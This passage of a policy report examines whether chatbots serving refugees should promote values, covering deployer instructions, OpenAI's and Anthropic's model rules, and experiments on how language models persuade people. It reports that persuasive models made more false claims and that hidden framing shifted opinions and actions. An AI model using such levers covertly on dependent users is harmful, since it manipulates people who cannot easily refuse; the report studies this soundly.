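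These instructions were far cruder than anything an aid agency would write, so the experiment shows what deployers could do, not what they usually do. A model that ignored its instructions would be no better. Signpost relies on its model following instructions to be non-judgemental and make no political statements, and an agency that wants to correct a slant in Hindi needs a model that will follow the correction. Users' main protection is a limit on which instructions a deployer may give, which the models' developers can set.

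### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version keeps objectivity as the default. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), users and developers (those who build services on the models, including aid agencies and ministries) may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one based on what the user would probably like to hear. OpenAI has thus rejected reflective neutrality as a default. Most of the other rules are also defaults that users and developers can change, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026).

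In its March post, OpenAI explains that only an explicit instruction can override objectivity because requiring users to ask for a different stance on the facts keeps the change visible to them. But when a ministry gives the instruction in a system prompt, only the ministry can see it.

The post also repeats OpenAI's promise never to use system messages to deliberately compromise objectivity. The promise covers OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT, but not services that others build. A refugee asking about a war therefore loses this safeguard when using an agency's chatbot instead of ChatGPT, even if both run on the same model. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the October revision changed neither these "red line" principles nor the order in which the model should obey conflicting instructions.

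Deployers rank above users in that order, so the refugee can't remove a slant by asking. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) gives the example of a tutoring service that has told the model to give hints and not solutions. If a pupil tells the model to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, it should keep giving hints. In another example, a shop may have its assistant steer customers who ask about competitors back to the shop's own products. A ministry could write much the same instruction about its return programme, and an asylum seeker who asked about appeals would be less likely than a shopper to notice.

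That earlier version also warns the model against avoiding topics in a way that could, at scale, exclude some viewpoints from public life. Yet it allows a recipe app to decline questions about sport. People can easily find sports news elsewhere. If the only chatbot that works in Rohingya declines questions about politics, that is closer to what the warning describes, but neither the warning nor the recipe app example explains how a model can recognise the difference.

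On paternalism, the October version is fairly close to the soft paternalists. According to a passage Mowshowitz quotes, the model may point out consequences the user has overlooked, but it should not treat its guess about what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made. OpenAI has also added a default of following relevant social norms. For the woman whose husband forbids her to work, those could be the norms of her family, her community or the country she now lives in, and these may conflict.

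Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally keep its opinions to itself unless someone asks. Deployers may also change these defaults. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's document as rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue. An agency can check rules more easily before it signs a contract, but character may be more useful when a frightened user asks something the rules don't cover. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test of Claude's even-handedness that compared its answers to matched requests from the left and the right, but the test covered American politics, not the wars that refugees have fled.

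Anthropic's constitution lets deployers restrict what Claude does but not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the deployer's instructions, Claude should point someone whose life is at risk to emergency help. It should also tell users what it can't help with, even if it can't say why, so they can look elsewhere. OpenAI's fixed rules mostly concern physical harm, breaking the law and attempts to get around the order of authority. Deployers must also follow OpenAI's separate usage policies.

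Anthropic's rule about admitting a refusal would help captive users more than most of these promises, because it would show them what the service won't answer. A woman who asked an American-funded chatbot where to get a legal abortion would at least learn that it could not tell her. But the rule is meant to let users look for help elsewhere, and she may have nowhere else to look. And if she asked more generally about her options, the chatbot could list three and leave out abortion without refusing anything. The constitution also forbids Claude to mislead people through selective emphasis, which might cover such a list, but she could not tell that anything was missing.

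## How much can a chatbot change what people value?

A slant that users can't see matters more if chatbots change minds easily. Since late 2024, researchers have tested this on about 100,000 people. Most were British adults who took part for a small payment and could stop at any time, so the results are better evidence about single conversations with free users than about months of conversations with captive ones.

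### Conversations about refugees in Britain and Kenya

The experiments closest to this subject tried to change what people in host countries think about refugees. *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in the UK, with 554 people each, and one in Kenya with 250. The experiments used a fairly small OpenAI language model, and participants knew that they would be talking to a language model. As a comparison, one group chatted with it about cats and dogs. Another group read a flyer of facts about refugees, and the others had one of four conversations.

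In the first British experiment and the Kenyan one, participants answered the same questions before and after. The table shows how much more their answers rose than those of the cats-and-dogs group, in points out of 100. "Support" covers compassion, a sense of moral duty and willingness to help, and "policy" covers measures such as access to social services. Results marked "n.s." were not statistically significant, meaning chance could easily explain them.

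| Conversation | What the model did | Support, UK | Support, Kenya | Policy, UK | Policy, Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | Led the participant through a refugee's journey, asking what they felt | 9.7 | 12.6 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Empathy | Asked the participant to imagine refugees' feelings | 3.6 | 5.6 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| Interview | Asked about the participant's own views | 2.9 | 5.5 | 1.0 (n.s.) | 0.9 (n.s.) |
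| Debunking | Corrected false beliefs with facts | 1.1 (n.s.) | 6.9 | 1.3 (n.s.) | 6.4 |

Roleplay had the largest effect on support in both countries. The roleplay conversations were also longer, with twelve rounds instead of six, but in Kenya, where the researchers could adjust for time spent chatting, doing so barely changed the result.

None of the conversations significantly changed how warm or trustworthy people thought refugees were. Someone can evidently feel a stronger duty to help refugees without liking or trusting them more. If we define a value as something that shapes how a person sees others in general, these conversations did not clearly change people's values.

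In the second British experiment, participants answered questions only after the conversation, so that they would not try to be consistent with earlier answers. Roleplay still raised support by 7.7 points. Two weeks later, the difference was 5.9 points and no longer statistically significant, while the difference in policy endorsement was 9.6 points, with a p-value of 0.070. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if the conversation had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Bashardoust and colleagues calculate that they needed about 200 people per group to test an effect of this size properly, but they had roughly half that. The effect may well have lasted two weeks, but the experiment can't establish that it did.

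### A chatbot told not to persuade

The interview matters most to a deployer that wants to stay neutral. Support for refugees rose even though the instructions barred the model from introducing new facts and described its role as prompting reflection, "not to educate or persuade".

The evidence for this effect is weak. The p-values were 0.046 in the UK and 0.043 in Kenya, and both came from one-sided tests, which count only a change in the expected direction. A two-sided test would double them to about 0.09. The interview raised support by about one point more than reading the flyer did in each country, which was not statistically significant. In the second British experiment, the difference from the cats-and-dogs group straight after the conversation was 1.4 points, which was also not significant. That result is too imprecise to rule out the earlier estimate of 2.9 points.

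If the effect is real, its direction needs explaining, because the model had no instructions to favour refugees. Its instructions were to explore inconsistencies in what people said and to ask at the end whether anything had made them think differently. If the model questioned inconsistencies more readily in hostile remarks than in friendly ones, it would push people one way while only asking questions. Thinking about refugees for ten minutes might also make people kinder, whoever asks the questions, or participants might have guessed which answers the researchers hoped for. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

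The researchers chose the interview, though, because earlier work suggests that people change their attitudes more readily when they produce the arguments themselves. Judged by its purpose, the interview was therefore value promotion, even though the researchers disclaimed this in their instructions to the model. An agency that checked its system prompt only for words like "persuade" would have approved it. A chatbot that asks the husband who forbids his wife to work "What would she say about that?" makes no claim and gives no advice, but whoever wrote the question may well hope for a particular answer.

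Ordinary answers can also change opinions unintentionally. *AI’s hidden bias* (Yale University, 2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events influenced readers' social and political views. This happened even when the questions were neutral and the facts correct, according to *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026). *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) asked 336 people whether to change American defence spending. Those who talked to a chatbot that framed the matter around particular values made significantly different budget choices from those who talked to a neutral one, although the researchers controlled the content. Both results suggest that deployers should worry about how true statements are framed as well as about false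 statements.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Much larger experiments have tested models that openly argued for one side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models talk to 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, though participants could leave after two exchanges and still collect their fee. Across all versions tested, opinions moved an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale towards the model's side.

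The researchers also compared eight ways of arguing. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points when it was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's own values, did worse than that basic instruction. Tailoring the argument to what the model knew about the person added less than half a point on average.

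This is some reassurance, because a service may gain little influence from information about whether a father worries more about religion or about his daughter's prospects. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. It also found no clear gain from interaction, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word written message. The British result on conversation probably deserves more weight because the sample was very large.

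Making chatbots more persuasive also made them less accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to persuade people with information, 62% of its claims passed fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would shift people's views by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because a model told to invent facts was no more persuasive.

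*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Hause Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 US presidential election, in which more than 2,300 Americans talked to a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The model had instructions to stick to facts, and most of its claims were accurate, but models arguing for right-leaning candidates made substantially more false claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. An agency that asks its chatbot to argue for a value "using only facts" might similarly find the chatbot more reliable on some values than on others.

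The models in those experiments are now old. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Coaching from the same AI did not close the gap.

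The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether they felt their partner had made things up.

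This may also explain why correcting false beliefs did so little to improve British attitudes to refugees. Bashardoust and colleagues limited the model to two or three sentences at a time, so it couldn't make as many claims as the political persuaders did. Their own explanation is that attitudes to refugees depend more on identity and a sense of threat than on facts. The Kenyan result fits that explanation less well, because corrections there worked about as well as the appeal to empathy.

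### Opinions, stated support and actions

A father could come to think that 16 is too young to marry, tell the chatbot he will wait, and still go ahead with the wedding. Experiments measure changes in beliefs, stated intentions and behavior separately, and some last longer than others.

| Kind of change | What researchers measured | Straight after | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion | Preference for Harris or Trump | 2 to 3 points | About a third left after a month |
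| Opinion | Views on British political issues, after talking to GPT-4o in the 2025 experiments | Fully counted as 100% | 36% to 42% left after a month |
| Opinion | Views on British political issues, 2026 experiments | 12.9 points | 1.9 points after 5 to 10 months |
| Stated support | Support for refugees after roleplay, second British experiment | 7.7 points | 5.9 points after two weeks, not significant |
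| Action | Giving part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children | 21 pence more | No detectable effect after about 4.5 months |

Shifts in opinion fade, but part of the change can last for most of a year after a conversation of about 15 minutes with a chatbot. In the same 2026 experiments, the effects of human persuaders had become undetectable by then.

The donations come from a contest between Claude Opus 4.6 and professional fundraisers. The fundraisers raised about 7 pence more than a chat on an unrelated topic did. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test of action, in which models asked British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Talking to the model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

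The versions of the chatbot that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. Supplying information about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign. Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. An agency therefore can't judge how much its chatbot affects people's actions by asking about their opinions.

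For the asylum seeker whose claim has failed, the petition results matter more than any of the figures on opinion. A government assistant may not be able to convince him that going home is wise. But if he already half wants to go, the results suggest that a short conversation could get him to sign up to return, and he would have left before the effect faded, which takes months. Signing a petition is a small commitment, though, and he would presumably think much harder about flying back to a country he had fled. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that their results may not carry over to decisions with higher stakes.

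### What might differ for captive users

None of these experiments tested a chatbot on people who relied on its owner for food, papers or a place to live. Even the refugee study recruited members of the public through a website that pays people to take part in research. Any estimate for captive users therefore has to consider how their conditions differ from those in the experiments.

Of the study conditions, attention would change most in a refugee service. The petition researchers say paying participants gave them "a degree of captive attention" that would be hard to get elsewhere. A refugee service gets that attention without paying for it, because people come back whenever they need a document or a doctor. They may also read more carefully than paid volunteers do. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of political conversations with AI, discarded 27% of the completed submissions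 from its first session after quality checks.

A service can also talk to the same user many times. The experiments mostly measured the effect of a single conversation on an issue, and the 2026 contest with debaters leaves open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect or increase it. A course like ALMA could repeat them over months, which no experiment here has tried. Vargiu and Nai point out that voters hear many competing messages and can ignore a source they dislike. Someone with only one working chatbot in their language may hear fewer opposing views and has less chance to ignore the chatbot.

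Other differences would make the effects smaller. Many services answer over WhatsApp, on small screens, and short replies leave less room for the many claims that made the AI so persuasive. Limiting the AI to the length and speed of human replies made it 4.2 points less persuasive. Most participants were also fluent in English, the language in which models tend to work best.

Distrust may matter even more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. A Rohingya refugee who remembers what happened to the community's fingerprints has a stronger reason for suspicion than an American who has heard that ChatGPT is left-wing. People may also resist persuasion on subjects they know from experience, as Rwandan listeners did when a radio drama contradicted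 their memories of violence.

The effect will therefore probably depend on the subject. Newcomers have few settled opinions about the host country's courts, schools or benefits, so a slanted answer could easily shape what they believe. One conversation is less likely to change their values on marriage, religion or the war they fled. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an experiment with 1,968 people, suggests that a chatbot might make someone less certain even on these subjects.

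Stated support is the least trustworthy measure for captive users, because some will give whatever answer they think protects their rations. Better evidence would require researchers whom users don't depend on and who follow them for months. Consent would again be a problem, because an experiment in persuasion is acceptable only if people can refuse it, and those who feel free to refuse are probably the least captive. Researchers could avoid part of this problem by comparing two wordings that an agency would use anyway, such as replies about return that mention appeals either first or last.

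## When should a service promote a value, and when should it stay neutral?

Experiments could show an agency exactly how each wording affects people, but not which wording it should use. Aid organisations have rules about AI and about how to treat the people they serve, but these give little guidance on when an answer may favour a value.

### What the existing rules settle

UNHCR's AI Approach (2025) names the four humanitarian principles as its guides and promises that displaced people will help design UNHCR's AI tools. UNHCR wants the planned assistant for its help sites to explain people's rights, so it regards rights information as part of its job. But the document has no rule for questions on which users disagree about values, such as who is to blame for a war.

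Many aid organisations also follow the *Core Humanitarian Standard on Quality and Accountability* (CHS Alliance, Groupe URD and Sphere, current edition 2024), a voluntary code of nine commitments to people in crisis. It doesn't mention AI, but it covers any communication with the people an organisation serves. It requires organisations to explain people's rights, but specifies only those that follow from the organisation's own commitments. On a strict reading, a chatbot could meet this requirement by telling a woman how to complain about her ration, without mentioning that she is allowed to take a job. The code also requires organisations to understand the local culture and pay attention to the most marginalised people, but it doesn't explain what to do when a husband appeals to that culture and his wife is the marginalised person.

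The Red Cross has concentrated on who makes decisions and who supplies the technology. The ICRC adopted an AI policy in 2024, which ICRC's *Artificial intelligence ethics and armed conflict* calls an "aspirational tool". *Humanitarian accountability of technology* (2025), an ICRC and IFRC proposal for a wider resolution, would extend neutrality to the choice of supplier, so that nobody associates the Red Cross with a company involved in a conflict. Pierluigi and colleagues report that the American military used Anthropic's Claude in a targeting system during its strikes on Iran in spring 2026. An Iranian refugee might therefore object to any chatbot that runs on Claude, however balanced its answers are. But a supplier with no part in any war could still provide a model whose answers favor one side.

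The most detailed rules come from SAFE AI. The CDAC Network, an alliance for trustworthy information in crises, runs the project with the Alan Turing Institute and Humanitarian AI Advisory. CDAC Network's *SAFE AI* sorts uses of AI into three tiers. A chatbot that affects people's access to information belongs in the highest tier, where the agency must design it with the people it serves. *A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) asks agencies to check whether their data, infrastructure or partners could align them with a party to a conflict. It also says people have a right to know when automation affects decisions about them.

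Under the project's guidance, agencies and communities should agree on "red lines", things the system must never do. The examples given are about data, contact with children and life-altering decisions. A chatbot could stay within all of these lines and still encourage people to go home. A user could also know that a machine wrote the answer without knowing which values it was instructed to favour. The framework is also voluntary. The project plans an independent audit, but for now agencies apply the framework to themselves.

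Many organisations have no AI rules. *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026), by the Humanitarian Leadership Academy and Data Friendly Space, reports a January survey of 1,729 people in the aid sector. Of these, 95.3% used AI tools at work, but only 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The share with a policy was 39% in UN agencies and 13% in local organisations, whose staff were the most likely to use AI daily. People chose whether to respond, so the survey probably attracted those who already used AI. It covered how staff use AI, mostly for writing and translating, and not what chatbots tell refugees. Still, a caseworker who drafts replies with ChatGPT may pass on a slant that nobody at the agency chose.

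### A procedure for deciding

The procedure below is original to this report and draws on the ethics, law and evidence in the earlier sections. No agency has adopted it. A deployer would work through it for each sensitive topic before launch.

1. State the relevant facts and law accurately, and say how certain they are.
2. Where silence risks serious harm, add safety and rights information, even if the user did not ask for it.
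3. If the question is still contested, give an even-handed answer.
4. Promote a value only if all of these conditions hold:
   - The service tells users which value it promotes and who decided this.
   - Users' aid and legal status do not depend on how they respond.
   - Users can decline without giving a reason and keep the rest of the service.
   - Evidence from similar people shows that the promotion works and does not backfire.
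   - Users have given the deployer a mandate for it.

A question is contested here if people who accept the same facts and know the law still disagree about the answer. For example, people can disagree about whether a good marriage leaves room for two careers, even in a country whose law lets both spouses work. An army's denial that a shelling happened does not by itself make the question contested, because the army is disputing a fact.

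A service may make a plain recommendation without these conditions in two kinds of danger. If someone's life is in immediate danger, the service should tell them what to do, as soft paternalists would generally accept. Signpost's rule on discouraging self-harm fits this case. If a user plans something that would seriously harm a particular person who can't easily prevent it, the service may advise against it to protect that person.

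When its users are captive, a service has a stronger duty to answer them, but it must also meet a higher standard before promoting a value. The table shows how the conditions for promotion could become stricter.

| Condition | User with good alternatives | User with only one service | User who also depends on the deployer for aid or legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | A notice at the start | A label on each message that promotes the value | The same label, plus an explanation from someone outside the agency |
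| No link to aid or status | A clear promise | Separate records | A separate organisation runs the programme |
| Declining | Users can switch it off | Users can switch it off and still get full answers | Nothing starts until the user asks for it |
| Evidence | Results from similar people elsewhere | A small trial with these users | An independent trial that follows people for months and looks for harm |
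| Mandate | Consultation | Approval by a representative group | Approval by secret vote, including from those most at risk |

Few deployers could meet the conditions in the last column today, so an agency that hands out food would rarely promote a contested value through its own chatbot. That seems right, given how men in Lukole interpreted equality messages from the organisation that fed their families.

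### Sample answers to the five questions

These answers assume an invented host country where adults may work without a spouse's permission, nobody may marry before 18, and people have 14 days to appeal a refused asylum claim. Staff would fill in the names and numbers and check the facts.

The man who has fled a war asks who is to blame for it. Suppose it is the invented war from the earlier example.

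> UN investigators found that the army shelled a town and killed 300 civilians, and that rebel fighters shot 12 prisoners. The laws of war forbid attacks on civilians and the killing of prisoners. People who accept these findings still disagree about who is to blame for the war. The government blames the armed uprising, and the opposition blames the arrests that came before it. I can send you the UN report, or tell you where to give evidence in private. If someone might search your phone, I suggest deleting this chat.

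This answer tells the man who killed whom and how many people died, but it does not add up the crimes to reach a verdict. If the army controls the area, even this answer could put him or the agency's staff in danger. The chatbot should then tell him that it can't discuss the war there, and it should name a source outside the country. He learns less from the chatbot, but he at least knows that the agency is leaving something out.

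The woman whose husband forbids her to work should first hear a question about whether anyone else can read the chat. If she says it is safe, the service could continue:

> The law here lets you work without your husband's permission. If he threatens you or locks you in, you can call this number at any hour. What you do is your decision. Some women ask a relative to speak to him, some start with work at home, and some decide to wait. I can tell you about jobs and childcare, or put you in touch with a caseworker or the refugee women's group.

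The women's group should supply the options, because its members know what has happened to women who tried them. The software can shuffle the order of the options. The reply states her legal right plainly but leaves her to judge whether a job is worth a fight at home. A weekly message encouraging women to work, by contrast, would have to pass the test for promotion. At present it would probably fail on evidence, since a moderated discussion of women in politics made attitudes in Juba more negative.

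The father's question about marrying off his 16-year-old daughter calls for a recommendation, since she would bear most of the harm.

> I understand that you are planning for your daughter's future. Nobody here may marry before 18, and a religious wedding does not change that. You could be prosecuted. Pregnancy is riskier at 16, and many girls who marry leave school. We advise you not to go ahead. If you are worried about money or her safety, you can tell me, because you may be able to get help with food or school costs. She can also talk to a counsellor in private.

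The service gives this advice once and does not follow it with lessons on family life. If he writes that the wedding is on Friday, the service should tell a child protection officer that day. When users first sign up, the service should tell them that it alerts child protection officers if a child is in serious danger. Some fathers will then avoid asking, which is a real drawback, but without this warning the service would be tricking them into reporting themselves.

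The asylum seeker whose claim has failed asks whether to go home.

> I can't tell you whether to go, but I can help you compare your choices. You have 14 days from the date on your letter to appeal, and this office gives free legal advice. Signing anything about return may end your appeal, so I suggest speaking to a lawyer first. If you stay after losing every appeal, you could face deportation. The government, which also decided your claim, pays for flights home and offers a grant. Here is the latest UN report on safety in your district.

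The answer should start with the appeal because he could lose that option within days. If he has already missed the deadline or lost his last appeal, it should start with what happens next. A government assistant should also pass him to an adviser who doesn't work for the government.

Suppose the mother who asks whether her religion permits contraception is Muslim.

> Muslim scholars differ. Many permit contraception that you can stop using, often only if both spouses agree. Some permit it only for particular reasons, such as health, and a few forbid it. Many object to sterilisation without a medical need. I can show you what scholars of your own tradition have written. This clinic offers free and private advice on every method, whatever you decide.

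If she were Catholic, the service should tell her that the Church teaches against artificial methods of birth control and permits natural ones, and that many Catholics, including some theologians, disagree. It should not invent the same range of official views. Being even-handed means reporting how opinion is actually divided, and the division is often uneven.

### Where others would answer differently

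Four kinds of critic would change these answers. A strict neutralist wants the service to avoid saying anything that could antagonize anyone, and a rights-based agency wants it to defend people's rights openly. The host government has laws to enforce and voters to satisfy. A participatory critic objects to outsiders writing the answers at all.

| Question | Strict neutralist | Rights-based agency | Host government | Participatory critic |
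|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is to blame for the war? | Decline, and offer practical help | Report the crimes and explain how victims can seek justice | Give the government's official position | Ask refugees from each side to agree on the wording |
| My husband forbids me to work | State the law and list jobs | Add that his ban violates her rights | Expect her to register for work | Let the women's group answer her |
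| I plan to marry off my daughter, 16 | State the law and the health risks, without advice | Urge him to stop and alert child protection | Warn him about prosecution | Have women who married young write the reply |
| Should I go home? | Give equal space to appeal and return | Put the danger and the right to appeal first | Put the flight and the grant first | Let people who went back describe what happened |
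| Does my religion permit contraception? | Refer her to a religious teacher | Tell her that the choice is hers | Give health facts and leave out doctrine | Let users choose which scholars to include |

The rights-based agency and the neutralist disagree most about the father. Humanitarian neutrality does not require anyone to stay silent about a danger to a child, so the sample answer follows the rights-based agency's position. The neutralist has a better case on the war, because one sentence could harm everyone who depends on the clinic.

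The rights-based agency would also tell the wife that her husband's ban violates her rights. She may need to hear that, and it may well be true under human rights law. If she asks whether he is allowed to forbid it, the service should answer no without hedging, but it should not tell her what a good wife would do, because she will have to live with the result.

The government's order for the return question is the hardest to accept, because it puts the option the government prefers before the one with a deadline. But the government is entitled to have the man told about the grant. A rights-based agency that left out the grant because it disliked returns would also be steering him.

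### Objections

A feminist critic could complain that the procedure treats equality as optional, because the service may tell a woman the law but needs a vote before it may tell her husband that women are his equals. The reply is that equality already governs how the service works. It answers women as fully as men, states their rights without balancing them against anyone's opinion, and warns them of danger. Only a campaign to change beliefs needs a mandate, and the agency can run that campaign in public, where people can argue with it.

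That reply is weaker where the law itself is unequal. Suppose the host country requires a wife to get her husband's consent before she takes a job. An accurate chatbot would have to tell her so, and she might think the agency agrees with the law. It should add what international human rights law says and where she can get legal help. But it can't give her a right that no local court will enforce, and an agency that only informs will do less to change such a law than one that campaigns against it. The procedure would accept this drawback and still keep campaigning out of the chat.

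A government could object that the procedure prevents it from pursuing a legitimate aim. Voters elected it, its schools teach democracy to every child, and the EU's Court of Justice lets it require refugees to learn about the society they have joined. The procedure allows most of this. A state assistant may teach the law, explain the reasons for it and help people prepare for a test, but it may not make anyone's benefits depend on agreeing with what it teaches.

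The government is right about the mandate, though. A state gets its authority from its voters, and it would be strange if newcomers could veto its courses. For governments, a public law that passes the European courts' test of pluralism could replace users' approval, if the government consults refugees and meets the other conditions. This is a large concession because most refugees can't vote where they live, so the procedure is most lenient towards the deployer with the most power over them.

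In practice, a model may not be able to follow the procedure. It has to identify contested questions, detect dangers that users mention only in passing, and do both equally well in Tigrinya. The evidence so far is discouraging. Models have hedged more about some groups' human rights than about others', and GPT-5.5 mostly missed signs of abuse when they were spread over a long conversation.

A deployer could reduce the problem by having people make most of the judgments in advance. Staff and users would write approved answers on the sensitive topics, and the model would only match each question to an answer, translate it and fill in local details. Suppose a service gets 10,000 messages a day and 2% of them touch on these topics. If the approved answers fit three-quarters of those 200 messages, the other 50 would go to a person. A team could probably manage that, though perhaps not at night.

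This makes the service less flexible, and a follow-up question can still take the model beyond the script. The model may also fail to recognise a sensitive message. No published test shows a model following such a procedure reliably. An agency that can't show that its model does so in a given language should use the model only for addresses and opening hours in that language and leave the rest to people. SAFE AI similarly suggests that a human expert should evaluate what the AI produces unless an error would do little harm.

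Another objection is that the procedure leaves most of the power with the deployer, who decides what is contested, what counts as serious harm and whether the evidence is good enough. This is largely correct, and better instructions can't fix it, because whoever writes them would still hold that power.

### Who decides?

In December 2024, the CDAC Network and FilmAid Kenya held workshops on AI with refugees in Kakuma and Kalobeyei, neighbouring settlements in Kenya. The network's *Addressing power dynamics in participatory AI for crisis-affected communities* calls this the first documented effort to involve refugee communities in designing and governing AI. McElhinney and colleagues report that one participant wanted a part in decisions "because we refugees are the ones affected". But people there also said that organisations had consulted them before and then ignored their views. The pilot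 had no working system, so it can't show whether an agency would obey a refugee veto.

McElhinney and colleagues admit that consultation is common in the aid sector but real co-design is rare. In the companion volume, *SAFE AI Tools and Guidance* (2026), they use the term "participation washing" for consultation that gives communities no real authority to decide, and for co-design that relies on unpaid work. This criticism predates AI. *Power to the People?* (2022), a history of participation in technology, quotes a French poster from May 1968 that conjugates "to participate" from "I" to "you" and ends with "they profit".

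Participation washing can happen even when an agency means well. Sharvari Bondre points out that it might invite the refugees who are easiest to reach, who tend to be educated and comfortable with technology. For a refugee chatbot, this would leave out women who share a husband's phone, who are among the people promotion could hurt most. *The urban right to AI* (2026) argues that participation also tends to be tokenistic when it starts after the goals and data are fixed, so people need a say when a public body commissions and buys a system. Once an agency has signed a contract for a course on equality, it can't easily ask refugees whether they want the course, only what they think of its tone.

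A service can also now appear to have consulted refugees without asking any, because a language model can play a thousand of them and answer a survey within minutes. Patrick Vinck and Phuong Pham, who co-founded KoboToolbox, a data-collection platform that many aid groups use, call this substitution in *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model*, because people are entitled to speak for themselves and to reject how others represent them. A simulated refugee can't give a service a mandate, though it might help staff find a confusing sentence in a draft.

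Suppose an agency wants to send weekly messages encouraging women in a camp to look for work. The process of getting a real mandate from residents would have to start before the agency chose a supplier or wrote the messages, and residents would need the option of having no messages. Someone who does not distribute aid would draw a random sample of residents, including people who never use the chatbot, and pay them for their time. These residents would see the actual messages in their own languages, hear what happened in other camps, and vote in secret so that nobody approves the messages for fear of losing their rations.

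The proposal could win a majority of all votes even though most women oppose it. If 100 women and 100 men vote, for example, and 40 women and 75 men are in favour, it passes by 115 votes to 85. Perhaps the men want the extra income and the women expect to do the housework as well. The agency should need a majority among the women, since the messages are aimed at them and they would bear most of the risk. If most women were in favour and most men against, the men should not have a veto. But the agency would have to take the men's anger seriously as a sign of danger to the women, and the women should know about it before they vote.

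A vote by users can give a service permission to promote a value, but it should not remove the facts, law and safety information that come earlier in the procedure, because individuals need them. If a large majority of a camp's residents voted that girls may marry at 16, the service would still have to tell the father what the law is.

Users also need a way to see what their decisions changed. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a ledger that links people's contributions to later changes in an AI system. An agency could use one to show that residents objected in March to a line about obedient wives and that staff removed it in April. It could also show which objections staff rejected and why. Because people arrive and leave, the mandate should expire after about a year, and users should be able to end it sooner. The SAFE AI guidance supports part of this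 by calling for communities to have the authority to make an agency pause or stop a system.

One experiment shows that members of the public can write rules for a model. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles that the company then used in training. *The urban right to AI* cites the project as an example and says it brought out tensions between values. But the participants didn't depend on Anthropic for food, and they could have used another model if they disliked the result.

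People displaced within their own country may find such a mandate especially hard to give. They are more than half of the people displaced by conflict and violence, but Bradley (2025), in *IDP perspectives on IDP participation*, finds that they have gained less than refugees from recent efforts at participation. Some still live under the government that drove them out, and voting on what a chatbot may say about that government would be dangerous for them. An agency serving them should not seek a mandate to promote anything political. It can still ask people in private whether the chatbot's answers are clear and useful, and whether those answers have put them in danger.

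## How can anyone check that a service keeps to its rules?

After residents vote on a set of messages, both they and the agency need a way to check whether the chatbot follows the result. The agency's system prompt may tell the model to be even-handed, but the model could follow that instruction only in English and not in Pashto, and perhaps nobody at headquarters reads Pashto. An audit compares what a service does with what its rules require. Researchers have already tested language models on refugees' questions, though more for accuracy and safety than for the values in the answers.

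### What native speakers found

The main test so far is the *Multilingual Humanitarian Response Eval (MHRE)* (2025), an open dataset from Taraaz, a nonprofit that studies how technology affects human rights. It has 120 pairs of questions on subjects such as health care, asylum procedures, schools and digital surveillance. Each pair asks the same thing in English and in Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish or Pashto. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small answered the questions, and eight linguists from Respond Crisis Translation, a group that translates for asylum seekers, made 655 evaluations of the answers in their own languages.

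They used six criteria: whether the user could act on the answer, factual accuracy, safety and privacy, tone and empathy, non-discrimination, and refusals and access to information. The last two relate most directly to values because they cover stereotypes about refugees and subjects a model won't discuss. Tone matters too, since a cold reply about contraception can convey disapproval. But none of the criteria measures whether an answer takes sides or pushes the user towards one choice. A polite, accurate and practical answer that put the flight home ahead of the appeal could score well on all six.

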